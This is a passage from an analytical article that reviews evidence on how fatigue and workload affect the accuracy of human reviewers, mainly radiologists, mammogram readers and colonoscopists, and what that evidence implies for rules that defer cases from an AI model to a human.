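| Poorer discrimination | 27% | 62% | 99% |
| Lapses | 10% | 58% | 80% |

All three changes reduce detection of faint signals, but only lapses cause her to miss many obvious ones.

McCarley and Yamani tested 99 young adults and found more lapses, a stricter threshold and poorer discrimination in the last part of the watch than in the first. Later work has consistently found lapses and stricter thresholds, but less evidence of poorer discrimination. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) compared the first and last four minutes of a watch. They found decisive evidence for lapses, strong evidence for a stricter threshold and only anecdotal evidence for poorer discrimination.

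Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached much the same conclusion in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. Another online study, *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, 2023), found that guessing changed too. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint that appears to be an earlier version of Gyles's paper, reported no change in discrimination. McCarley or Yamani took part in at least some of these replications, so they aren't fully independent. But *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people who had done a different task, also points to thresholds and lapses.

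If lapses are a large part of the problem, giving a tired reviewer easier cases won't help much, because during a lapse she can miss an obvious fraud as readily as a subtle one. A short break might help more, and feedback may help too. In an 18-minute task with 900 trials, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that sensitivity (d′) fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback and by 0.40 with it. But fraud analysts and radiologists often learn whether they were right much later, if at all.

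It is less clear that deferred work produces this kind of decrement. A double jump of Mackworth's pointer was brief, whereas a fraud alert stays on the screen until the analyst decides. In 1971, the attention researcher Donald Broadbent concluded from the experiments of the time that detection doesn't decline when signals stay visible. Reviewers must also answer every case, which may make lapses less likely than in tasks where staying silent counts as "no signal". But they can still look at a scan without taking it in, so the question should be tested on work more like theirs.

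### Radiologists before and after a working day

Krupinski and colleagues (2010) tested 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in the specialty) on 60 bone examinations, half of them with fractures. Each doctor read all the examinations before a day of clinical work and again afterward. *Fatigue in radiology* reports that the area under the curve (AUROC, the score used in the chest X-ray simulations) fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after.

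Readers also reported more fatigue and eye strain after work. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* adds that readers took longer to find the fractures, and that a second study, using CT scans, confirmed the decline. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that fracture detection fell more among residents than among fully trained radiologists.

The same people took both tests, so differences in skill between readers can't explain the result. The 30 easier cases always came first, but the order was otherwise random for each reader. The comparison can't separate the effect of workload from the effects of time awake and time of day, because by the second test the readers had read a day's worth of images, had been awake longer and were working later in the day.

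The decline was also small by the standards of the simulations. If a reader's accuracy fell steadily by the same 3.3 percentage points over the day, perfectly timed deferrals would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the system's accuracy, assuming the model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, as in the last section.

### Time of day

Mou and colleagues motivate their method with a larger effect, reported by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020). In that study, 197 radiologists at workshops read test mammograms, a third of which were from women with cancer. Specificity was 82.7% between 8 and 10 a.m. but 71.7% between 10 a.m. and noon, so readers would have wrongly flagged about 17 of every 100 healthy women in the earlier period and 28 in the later one.

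This was a difference between groups of radiologists who read images at different hours, although Mou and colleagues describe it as a decline. The researchers used existing records, so they didn't assign radiologists to particular hours. They adjusted for experience and specialist training, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading mammograms focus on early morning and mid afternoon* reports that specificity also recovered to 81.4% between 2 and 4 pm before falling to 74.0% between 4 and 6 pm. A lunch break might explain the recovery, but steadily growing fatigue would not. The variation in specificity was statistically significant (p = 0.027), while the differences in sensitivity (p = 0.441) and in an overall measure of accuracy (p = 0.120) were not.

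*Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011) reports an experiment that assigned 69 experienced breast radiologists to read the same 50 mammograms, 15 of them abnormal, at set hours between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. Sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups. But only about five radiologists read at each hour, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

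Other results are mixed. Krupinski (2010), in *Reader fatigue interpreting mammograms*, compared morning and afternoon sessions from several earlier mammography studies. In *The time course of cancer detection performance*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues report that readers in this comparison did slightly better in the morning, but warn that the retrospective design may have introduced bias. Some chest X-ray studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that readers detected fewer lung nodules at the end of the day, while others found no change. A fixed timetable of good and bad hours would therefore be a poor basis for a deferral rule.

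### Changes within a reading session

Cowley and Gale (1997), in *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, used data from a national scheme in which British radiologists tested themselves on a set of mammograms. Time of day made no significant difference, but performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes of reading. Slow readers may have made up more of the group still working at that point, which could confound this result.

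In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) describe that test set as 120 cases, about a third of them malignant. As the session went on, readers tended to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, as they would with a stricter threshold for flagging a case. However, the statistical analysis established only that performance wasn't constant.

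Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then reanalysed six other reading studies, combined into five datasets. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, from the start of a session to the end.

| Images read in a session | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 (p < 0.001) | +8 (p = 0.015) |
| About 50 mammograms | −7 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | +27 (p = 0.009) |
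| 100 chest X-rays | −8 (p = 0.021) | +5 (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 (p < 0.001) | +3 (not significant) |

The results differed by type of image, so they don't suggest one load curve for all radiologists. Readers of the bone X-rays improved, clearing many more normal cases by the end without missing noticeably more fractures. The figures for chest X-rays look more like the result of a stricter threshold. Performance collapsed only with the CT scans, which scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down for a difficult case. This makes the task more like a vigilance experiment than ordinary reading, in which radiologists control the pace.

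In every dataset that recorded time, readers spent between 9% and 23% less time on each case by the end. Eye-tracking data from the sessions of 50 mammograms showed that readers' eyes reached an abnormality as quickly as before, but they looked at suspicious places for 0.6 seconds less on average, so they seem to have spent less time deciding. Faster reading may reflect practice as well as fatigue, since readers of the shortest mammogram sets also became more accurate.

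None of the six studies was designed to measure change within a session. Most used only a few case orders, so a run of difficult cases near the end could look like fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues chose the studies because they had the raw data, and they didn't correct for running many statistical tests. The 41-point fall is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the smaller changes are less certain.

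### What test sets can show about daily work

Researchers use test sets with a high proportion of disease because cancers are rare in screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* used records from more than a million women, and screening found cancer in 0.82% of them. At that rate, a test with 30 cancers would need mammograms from about 3,700 women. With an enriched set, researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity in one sitting, give everyone the same images and know the right answer to every case. Such tests can show that people can perform worse under particular conditions, as they did after a working day in the fracture study.

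Laboratory experiments are much less informative about how much accuracy declines at work. A reader who expects half the cases to be positive may set her threshold for calling a case positive differently from one who expects one in a hundred. Mistakes on a test also harm no patient, so a tired reader has less reason to recheck a difficult scan.

These differences bias the result in different directions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that theories of vigilance predict a larger decline when disease is rare, in which case the tests understate the problem. But if readers were only adjusting to an unfamiliar test, the decline wouldn't occur in daily work. In the screening records, experts detected cancers at the same rate over the course of 200 women's mammograms after a break, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the test results.

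A deferral system's queue can contain a far higher proportion of positives than ordinary work does, which makes it more like a test set in this respect. But even so, only 11% of the bank's alerts were frauds, well below the 50% of cases that were positive in the bone, chest X-ray and CT studies.

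## Hospital records of radiologists' errors

Researchers who study hospital records usually count discrepancies, which are cases where a second radiologist disagreed with the first one's report. They call a discrepancy major if it could have affected the patient's care. Many of these studies link errors to busy or long shifts, but some of the best-known evidence would look much the same if workload had no effect on accuracy.

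### Why shifts with errors are busier

A hypothetical hospital has 100 quiet shifts of 20 scans each and 100 busy shifts of 80. Its radiologists average one error per 1,000 scans, however busy they are, so they would make about two errors on the quiet shifts and eight on the busy ones. The average shift has 50 scans, but an error occurs, on average, on a shift with 68. A researcher who compared shifts with errors to the rest would conclude that errors are associated with heavy workloads, even though each scan carried the same risk.

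One can calculate how large this effect should be. If the average volume of all shifts is μ and the standard deviation is σ, a small and constant error rate gives shifts with errors an average volume of about

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study in which Hanna and colleagues analysed 2,922,377 examinations from a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans for hospitals remotely, and found major discrepancies in 4,294 (0.15%). Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 67.6 for all shifts, a highly significant difference. But volume varied so much between shifts (standard deviation 60.2) that even with a constant error rate per scan, shifts with a major discrepancy would average about 121 examinations, or slightly fewer because shifts with several errors count only once. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence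 that busy radiologists made more errors per scan. It doesn't rule this out either, since the busiest shifts may have contained more quick and easy examinations.

Hanna and colleagues also found that radiologists worked faster on shifts with errors, reading 13 examinations an hour compared with 11 on other shifts. This comparison has the same problem, because a faster shift of the same length contains more examinations.

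Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, studied CT and MRI reports from specialists in brain and spine imaging at one American hospital. Shifts with an error averaged 46.6 examinations, and shifts without a documented error averaged 34.1. Some gap would appear even if the error rate per examination were constant, because busier shifts have more chances for error. Given the reported standard deviation of 18.6, a constant rate would put the average for shifts with an error at about 44, which would account for roughly four-fifths of the gap.

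Kasalak and colleagues compared each radiologist's workload on the day of an error with their own daily average, which at least keeps naturally fast readers from being mistaken for overloaded ones. Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that the Dutch team examined 49 errors on CT scans and found that workload on those days averaged 121% of normal, though it was below normal in 15 cases. Patient Safety Solutions' *Workload and Radiology Diagnostic Errors* (2023) adds that the errors came from three years of office-hours reports and were all missed abnormalities.

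Here too, more errors would fall on busy days even if the error rate were constant, because radiologists read more cases on those days. This effect would produce the whole 21% excess if a radiologist's daily workload had a standard deviation of 46% of its average, but an excess of only about 6% if the standard deviation were 25%. Without knowing how much workload varied from day to day, one can't tell how much of the excess is due to overload.

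### Errors per examination

In a later paper, *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, the American group (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) found 643 errors between 2014 and 2020, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations. They excluded shifts with ten or fewer examinations, many of which were probably administrative days.

| Examinations in the shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 |
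|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The rate nearly doubled between the first group and the third. It was lower in the last group, but few shifts were that busy, and Ivanovic and colleagues see no reason to think such shifts are safer. Dividing the less busy shifts more finely gave rates of 1.34 for shifts of up to 19 examinations, 1.88 for 20 to 28 and 2.6 for more than 28.

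From these figures, the researchers recommend a limit of between 19 and 26 examinations per shift. The data support a lower workload more strongly than that specific range. A computer searched for the cut-offs that separated high and low error rates most significantly, and such a search will find a "best" cut-off even if the error rate rises smoothly. The difference between shifts of up to 19 examinations and shifts of 20 to 28 could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

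The paper also overstates the benefit. It reports that the error rate at 67 to 90 examinations (3.03) was 226% higher than at 19 or fewer (1.34), but it was 2.26 times as high, which is 126% higher. Reducing the overall rate from 2.36 to 1.34 would remove 43% of the errors, not the 57% the paper suggests.

A case-control study by the same group supports the link with volume. The study included 564 examinations with errors, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. The researchers matched each one, usually with two error-free examinations of the same type by the same radiologist. Because the controls were examinations rather than shifts, busy shifts should be over-represented among them too, which largely removes the bias. Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) gives odds ratios of 1.27 for higher shift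 volume and 1.69 for weekend work. Volume was associated with errors on weekdays but not at weekends.

The same study found that errors were more common when radiologists took longer over an examination, with an odds ratio of 1.18. The difficulty of the scans could explain this. Suppose radiologists spend four minutes on an easy scan and misread 1%, and spend ten minutes on a hard scan and misread 6%. The records will show more errors after slow readings, but cutting the time for hard scans to four minutes would presumably cause more errors. In a small experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read 12 studies at their usual speed and 12 at twice that speed. They missed an average of 1.2 major findings at the usual speed and 3.2 at the faster one, though one of the five did better at the faster speed. The case-control study also measured reading time from the completion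 of the previous report, so it would include any phone calls or breaks between reports.

Busy shifts may also change the kind of error that radiologists make. In the 2023 paper by Ivanovic and colleagues, 84% of errors were perceptual, meaning that the radiologist didn't notice the abnormality. These errors came from shifts averaging 49.5 examinations, while errors of interpretation came from shifts averaging 43.3. A constant error rate can't easily explain this difference, because it would raise both averages equally. Hurried radiologists may search less thoroughly, or busy shifts may include more scans with easily overlooked abnormalities.

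### Errors that nobody finds

An error rate per examination still counts only the errors that someone finds. At the American hospital, radiologists found errors by reviewing reports that someone had later amended and by rechecking three randomly chosen examinations each time they were assigned to clinical work. Ivanovic and colleagues cite earlier estimates that radiologists make major errors on 2% to 6% of examinations. If that was true at this hospital, the records contained only about one in every eight to 25 errors.

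If the hospital found 5% of errors from quiet shifts and 10% from busy ones, its records would show twice as many errors per examination on busy shifts even if radiologists were equally accurate on both. This could happen if busy shifts had more inpatients, whose doctors might notice a mistaken report sooner. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the measured difference is small enough for uneven detection to matter.

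The people who recheck reports can get tired as well. At the hospital near Shanghai described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior radiologists checked every emergency report during the same shift. They corrected 22.9% of reports from the first half of the night and 19.0% from the second half. Perhaps the junior radiologists improved after settling in and getting feedback, or because their workload fell from 30.1 to 10.3 reports an hour. But the correction rate would also fall by about the same amount if the juniors made errors on 25% of reports all night and the seniors caught 92% of these errors early on and 76% later.

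### Hours worked and time of day

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) cites a finding by Hanna and colleagues that radiologists' errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. If scans arrived steadily and the error rate were constant, the average error in a ten-hour shift would occur at five hours. Either the radiologists became less accurate late in their shifts, or they read far more examinations then. Determining which would require the number of examinations read in each hour, as well as the number of errors.

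Several other studies report error rates. *Fatigue in radiology* also describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 examinations read by ten residents who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. In *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, Patel and colleagues (2020) analysed 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that radiologists in advanced training had read alone outside normal hours. Senior colleagues had rechecked every scan within ten hours.

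*Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) has by far the largest sample, 5.88 million teleradiology examinations. The most recent study, *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026), covers 993 CT and MRI scans from 21 nights in Nottingham.

| Study | Comparison | Earlier or daytime | Later or overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
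| Ruutiainen and colleagues | Earlier hours, last two hours | 1% | 2% |
| Patel and colleagues | Day, night | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Patel and colleagues | First half of night, second half | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, common scans | Day, night | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Zhou and colleagues, advanced scans | Day, night | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| Dean and colleagues | Before 2 a.m., after 2 a.m. | 14.8% | 14.1% |

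The rows aren't comparable with each other because the studies defined errors and checked for them differently. For instance, Dean and colleagues counted every discrepancy, and most were minor.

Patel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that something other than the number of scans affects accuracy. The radiologists read fewer scans in the second half of the night than in the first (3,358 against 4,537) but made more errors (125 against 115). The error rate in the first half was not clearly different from the daytime rate, so most of the difference between day and night came from the second half. Every scan was rechecked, so finding an error didn't depend on a doctor or patient noticing a problem.

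By then, though, the radiologists had been working for longer, had probably been awake for longer and were reading at an hour when people normally sleep. The study can't separate these causes. Night scans may also have been harder, for example if patients who arrived at four in the morning were more seriously ill. Ten of the 32 radiologists did not have a higher error rate at night than by day.

Aquino and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanna and colleagues had radiologists read a test set of bone X-rays once after nine hours of day work and once after nine hours of night work. The radiologists did worse after the night shift, so hours worked can't fully explain their errors.

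The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that major discrepancies increase more at night for difficult examinations. The overnight rate was higher than the daytime rate by one per 10,000 for common examinations, such as X-rays and ordinary CT scans, and by eight per 10,000 for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels. The paper also gives a risk ratio of 0.57 for common examinations by day compared with overnight, but the raw rates imply about 0.93, so any larger effect must come from the statistical adjustment. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping advanced examinations for daytime when they can wait.

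Dean and colleagues found no significant difference between one-hour blocks of the night (p = 0.37). Their results also show little sign of an effect of pace. The residents reported about 6.4 scans an hour between 11 p.m. and midnight but only 2.7 between 6 and 7 a.m., and discrepancy rates were 14.8% and 17.9% respectively. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of fatigue. The rate of errors that could have changed a patient's treatment was 5.9% before 2 a.m. and 5.3% afterwards, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.3. That range includes an increase like the 1.2 points in Patel and colleagues' study.

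The type of scan mattered much more in Nottingham. Consultants disagreed with 21.6% of reports on scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis but only 5.4% of those on scans of blood vessels. A small change in the mix of scans late at night could therefore look like an effect of fatigue or hide a real one.

Other records are similarly mixed:

- Sammer and colleagues, also described by Aquino and colleagues, studied children's radiologists and counted cases that colleagues had picked out as worth learning from. The rate was highest from 5 to 10 p.m. and lowest from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., even though the night shift had the highest volume per hour.
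- *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* examined 2,947 ankle X-rays and found more discrepancies outside normal working hours. It considers a lower workload at night a plausible explanation, which is the opposite of the usual theory.
- *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* studied the staff who take X-rays and flag possible abnormalities. Average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, but accuracy did not differ significantly between shifts (p = 0.16).

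### Fatigue over a week

Studies conflict on whether fatigue builds up over several days, perhaps because researchers measured different things. In research that Aquino and colleagues cite in support of regular breaks, a computer compared 117,402 draft reports by residents with the final versions and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. On Fridays, the average score fell from 0.85 at 8 a.m. to 0.69 at 5 p.m. On late shifts, scores declined steadily from Monday to Friday. They recovered temporarily after lunch and when a rested resident joined a shift.

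The recovery after lunch is hard to explain unless fatigue played some part. But the score measures how much a senior doctor edited a report, not whether the diagnosis was wrong. A resident may write clumsily late in the day and still make the correct diagnosis. Some of the correlations were very strong, such as −0.93 between similarity and the hour on day shifts, but they describe hourly averages. Individual reports varied so widely that the time of day would be a poor guide to any one report's quality.

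*Resident-faculty overnight discrepancy rates as a function of number of consecutive nights* measured how often significant corrections were made to 8,488 reports by residents working seven nights in a row. The estimated rate was 2.17% on Monday, 2.35% on Thursday and 2.05% on Friday, with no sign that accuracy declined. Hanna and colleagues saw more discrepancies after more consecutive days of work, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

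### The dispute over limits

Ivanovic and colleagues argue that workload limits would prevent many errors, and they cite recommendations from other countries. In 2012 the Royal College of Radiologists in Britain recommended reading no more than six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex. In 2022 the Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four an hour. Over a nine-hour shift, the British recommendation would allow up to 54 examinations and the Japanese up to 36, so the proposed American range of 19 to 26 is considerably stricter. The American College of Radiology has no such guideline.

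Opponents of mandatory limits agree that accuracy must decline at some workload, but object that nobody has measured where this happens, so any limit would be arbitrary. Some fast readers are more accurate than some slow ones. Making people read more slowly might also lead them to doubt correct findings or report abnormalities that aren't there. If the number of scans stays the same, a limit on reading speed makes the working day longer, while a limit on both speed and hours leaves scans unread.

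The opponents cite the limit on American medical residents' working hours as a warning. New York limited residents to 80 hours a week in 1989, and the doctor who led the commission behind the rule later admitted that its members chose the number by informal reasoning. Shorter hours improved residents' lives, but a meta-analysis found no consistent benefit to patients. The opponents want researchers first to measure how individual radiologists' accuracy changes with speed, across many hospitals and types of scan.

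They are right that the records don't justify a specific national limit. Ivanovic and colleagues say that a six-hour shift needs a different threshold from a 12-hour one, and that each hospital should ideally analyse its own data. But current workloads are arbitrary too, since they come from staffing and demand rather than measurements of accuracy. A hospital that lowers its limit, rechecks a random sample of reports and then adjusts the limit would learn something it can't learn by waiting for better studies.

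A deferral system weakens the objection about unread scans, because the model can read whatever the radiologist doesn't. But it may not reduce her workload. If a model did half the work, a hospital trying to save money might employ fewer than half as many radiologists, leaving each with more scans than before.

### Using the records for a deferral rule

Of these records, the 2024 error rates from Ivanovic and colleagues come closest to showing how error rates change with workload. Suppose a radiologist has 60 examinations in a shift and a model takes 34 of them, leaving her with 26. If volume causes the difference in error rates, her recorded rate would fall from 2.44 to 1.59 per 1,000 examinations. Total errors would then fall as long as the model made fewer than 3.1 errors per 1,000 on its 34 examinations, counted in the same way.

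That is about 27% more errors than she makes at her current workload, and nearly twice as many as she would make at the lighter one. The standard rule would keep sending her those examinations because she is more accurate on them. The records give some support to deferring fewer cases than the standard rule does, but the benefit depends on an effect that nobody has shown to be causal.

The decline in accuracy is harder to estimate because most errors go unrecorded. If the true error rate averaged 4% and the hospital detected the same share of errors at every volume, the error rate would rise from about 2.3% on shifts of up to 19 examinations to 5.1% on shifts of 67 to 90. Each extra examination would lower accuracy by around 0.05 percentage points, a quarter of the decline in the invented example of 100 fraud alerts. The decline would be half as steep if the true average were 2%, and 1.5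 times as steep if it were 6%.

A curve relating errors to the number of examinations in ordinary shifts may not apply once a model has removed the easy scans, because 26 difficult scans could take as long as 50 mixed ones. The curve counts missed abnormalities and false alarms together, so it can't show whether a deferral system should protect sensitivity or specificity. It also doesn't separate pace from hours worked, since 30 examinations could mean a rushed evening or a leisurely day.

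A hospital could build a better curve of error rate against workload by recording when each shift began and what kinds of scans it contained, then rechecking randomly chosen examinations at several workloads. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, it would have to recheck about 3,800 examinations at each of two workloads. At three rechecks per shift, that would take nearly 1,300 shifts at each workload.

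## Trials in breast screening and colonoscopy

The English breast screening programme routinely collects information similar to what hospitals would get by rechecking thousands of scans at each workload, which few could do. Two trained readers examine every woman's mammograms, a computer records when each of them decides, and many of the cancers they miss later appear in the cancer registry.

### Reversing the reading order

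Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, used this system for a randomised trial with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Readers work through mammograms in batches, typically of about 35 women. In half the batches, both readers followed the same order, and in the other half, one of them worked in reverse. If attention fades over a batch, two readers who follow the same order are both least attentive when they reach the last women, but if one works in reverse, that reader sees those women first, while still fresh.

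The change made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order (95% interval for the difference: −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points). Rates of recall for further tests (4.14% and 4.17%) and disagreement between readers (3.43% and 3.48%) were also about equal. At most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it.

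This is weaker evidence against fatigue than it looks. Let m(t) be the chance that a reader misses a cancer at point t of a batch, with t running from 0 to 1, and suppose that it rises steadily by d in all. If the two readers err independently and a cancer escapes only when both miss it, then reversing one reader's order reduces the share of cancers that escape by

$$\int_0^1 m(t)^2\,dt-\int_0^1 m(t)\,m(1-t)\,dt=\frac{d^2}{6}$$

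If each reader's sensitivity fell by ten percentage points over a batch, reversing the order would save 0.17% of cancers, or about nine in a group of nearly 600,000 women. The trial's interval extends to about 240. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had planned to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, which on these assumptions would take a fall in sensitivity of more than 50 points. (A decline concentrated in a few hard-to-see cancers would show up more easily.)

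The recall decisions confirm that the comparison was insensitive. Individual readers' recall rate fell from 6.4% of women at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th position, but this large change did not appear in the difference between the two groups.

Results by position are more informative. A reader's odds of detecting a cancer were nearly the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.05). Pairs of readers found cancer in 0.85% of women in both their first batch of the day and later batches. But 40 mammograms take only 20 to 30 minutes, and a decline might take longer to appear.

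### Sessions of up to 200 women

Many of the English readers went straight from one batch to the next. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a later analysis of the same trial, joined these batches into sessions that ended when a reader entered no decision for 20 minutes. It tracked first readers as they read mammograms from up to 200 women, which takes most readers more than two hours. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists in much the same way, counting 15 minutes without a decision as a break.

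| Women read since last break | Recall rate, England | Seconds per woman, England | Sensitivity, Norway | Specificity, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (10th in Norway) | 4.66% | 73.7 | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 | 86.9% | 95.5% |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 | 84.8% | 96.2% |
| 300th | – | – | 82.4% | 96.8% |

(The English recall rates come from an adjusted model that leaves out the first woman in each session, which may be why they start below 6.4%.)

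Readers in both countries flagged fewer women as they went on. In England, recalls fell whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so the order of the women didn't explain the drop. Recalls there also fell in the same way when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so the drop didn't come from stricter readers working for longer.

The English researchers concluded that cancer detection didn't change and that overall accuracy improved because there were fewer false alarms. But their odds ratio for detection was 0.998 for every five women read, which compounds to a detection rate about 8% lower after 200 women, with a 95% interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. In Norway, the rate at which radiologists caught cancers fell slightly, by about 10% between the 10th and the 200th woman. The English result therefore doesn't contradict the Norwegian one.

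A stricter threshold could explain nearly all of the change in both. The Norwegian figures imply that d′ barely changed, from 2.83 at the 10th woman to 2.80 at the 200th. In England, false alarms fell from roughly 3.9% of women to 2.5%. In the simple signal detection model, a reader who caught, say, 75% of cancers at first and reduced her false alarms this much only by raising her threshold would then catch 68%, a relative fall of 9%. The English researchers suggest that the true loss could be smaller, because readers recall women so readily at first that the women they later stop recalling seldom have cancer.

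Whether the readers got worse depends on how serious each kind of error is. At the 200th woman, Norwegian radiologists caught about 0.4 fewer cancers and flagged about 15 fewer healthy women per 1,000 than at the 10th. A programme would accept that trade-off only if it considered a missed cancer no worse than some 30 to 50 false alarms. A false alarm in Norway also has fairly minor consequences, since radiologists first discuss the case and may decide not to recall the woman.

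The Norwegian figures also have weaknesses. Radiologists caught 93.2% of cancers among the first three women in a session, apparently because colleagues sometimes told them about suspicious cases, which they then read first. Backmann and colleagues left those positions out of their model, but the practice may have removed some obvious cancers from the rest of the session. The researchers also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. Faster reading explained an estimated 17% of the fall in cancers caught.

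Breaks partly reversed the change in threshold. English readers recalled about 5% of women when they started after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. In a programme that screens two million women a year, recalling 4.66% instead of 3.24% would mean 28,400 more recalls. The researchers therefore advise letting readers choose when to stop instead of making breaks compulsory. If a deferral system sent mammograms in short bursts, readers might spend more of the day at the start of a session, when they recall the most women.

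### The MASAI trial

These studies observed readers at their existing workloads. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a way to reduce that workload, randomly assigning 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's mammograms, and the AI also marked suspicious findings on the images.

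ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that in early analyses, reading workload was 44% lower (about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200) and 29% more cancers were detected.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). A difference this size could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse. The medical reference service epocrates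 reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups and that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than with ordinary double reading, which achieved 73.8%.

The trial can't show how much of this improvement came from the lower workload. Radiologists in the AI group may have found more cancers because the software marked them, because they knew from the sorting which women were at higher risk, or because they had less to read, and all of these changed together. MASAI also randomised women rather than radiologists. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any relief from fatigue would have helped both and would not show up in the comparison.

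The Norwegian figures suggest that the lighter load accounted for a small part of the 29% increase in cancers detected in MASAI. Halving a session of 200 women would move the average position from the 100th to the 50th. Sensitivity was 86.9% at the 100th position and 87.8% at the 50th, so halving the session would increase the number of cancers detected by about 1%. Measuring the effect directly would require a trial that gave some radiologists shorter lists than others, with the same AI support and reading rules.

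### Colonoscopy by hour of the day

Reading a mammogram takes about a minute, but a colonoscopy takes around half an hour of physical work. The doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and searches for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate isn't the same as sensitivity, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed.

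Evidence from colonoscopies without AI is mixed on whether detection falls during the day. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 1,083 procedures in which polyp detection fell by 4.6% with each hour of the day and by 5.4% with each procedure the doctor had already done. Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion from a sample of 86,624 in *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day*.

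But Lee, Jensen and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting*, found no association between adenoma detection and the time of day or the number of earlier procedures, even after adjusting for the complexity of those procedures. Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) gives an odds ratio of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03) between morning and afternoon for 76,445 procedures. In routine screening, where doctors found adenomas in 28.9% of patients, that interval is consistent with a difference of at most about one percentage point.

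Working patterns may explain some of the disagreement. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study in which doctors who worked all day found adenomas in 26.1% of patients in the morning and 21.0% in the afternoon. They also cite studies in which working three-hour shifts, or allowing 45 minutes for each patient, seemed to prevent this decline. This suggests that accumulated work or rushing matters more than the time of day.

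### Whether AI removes the decline

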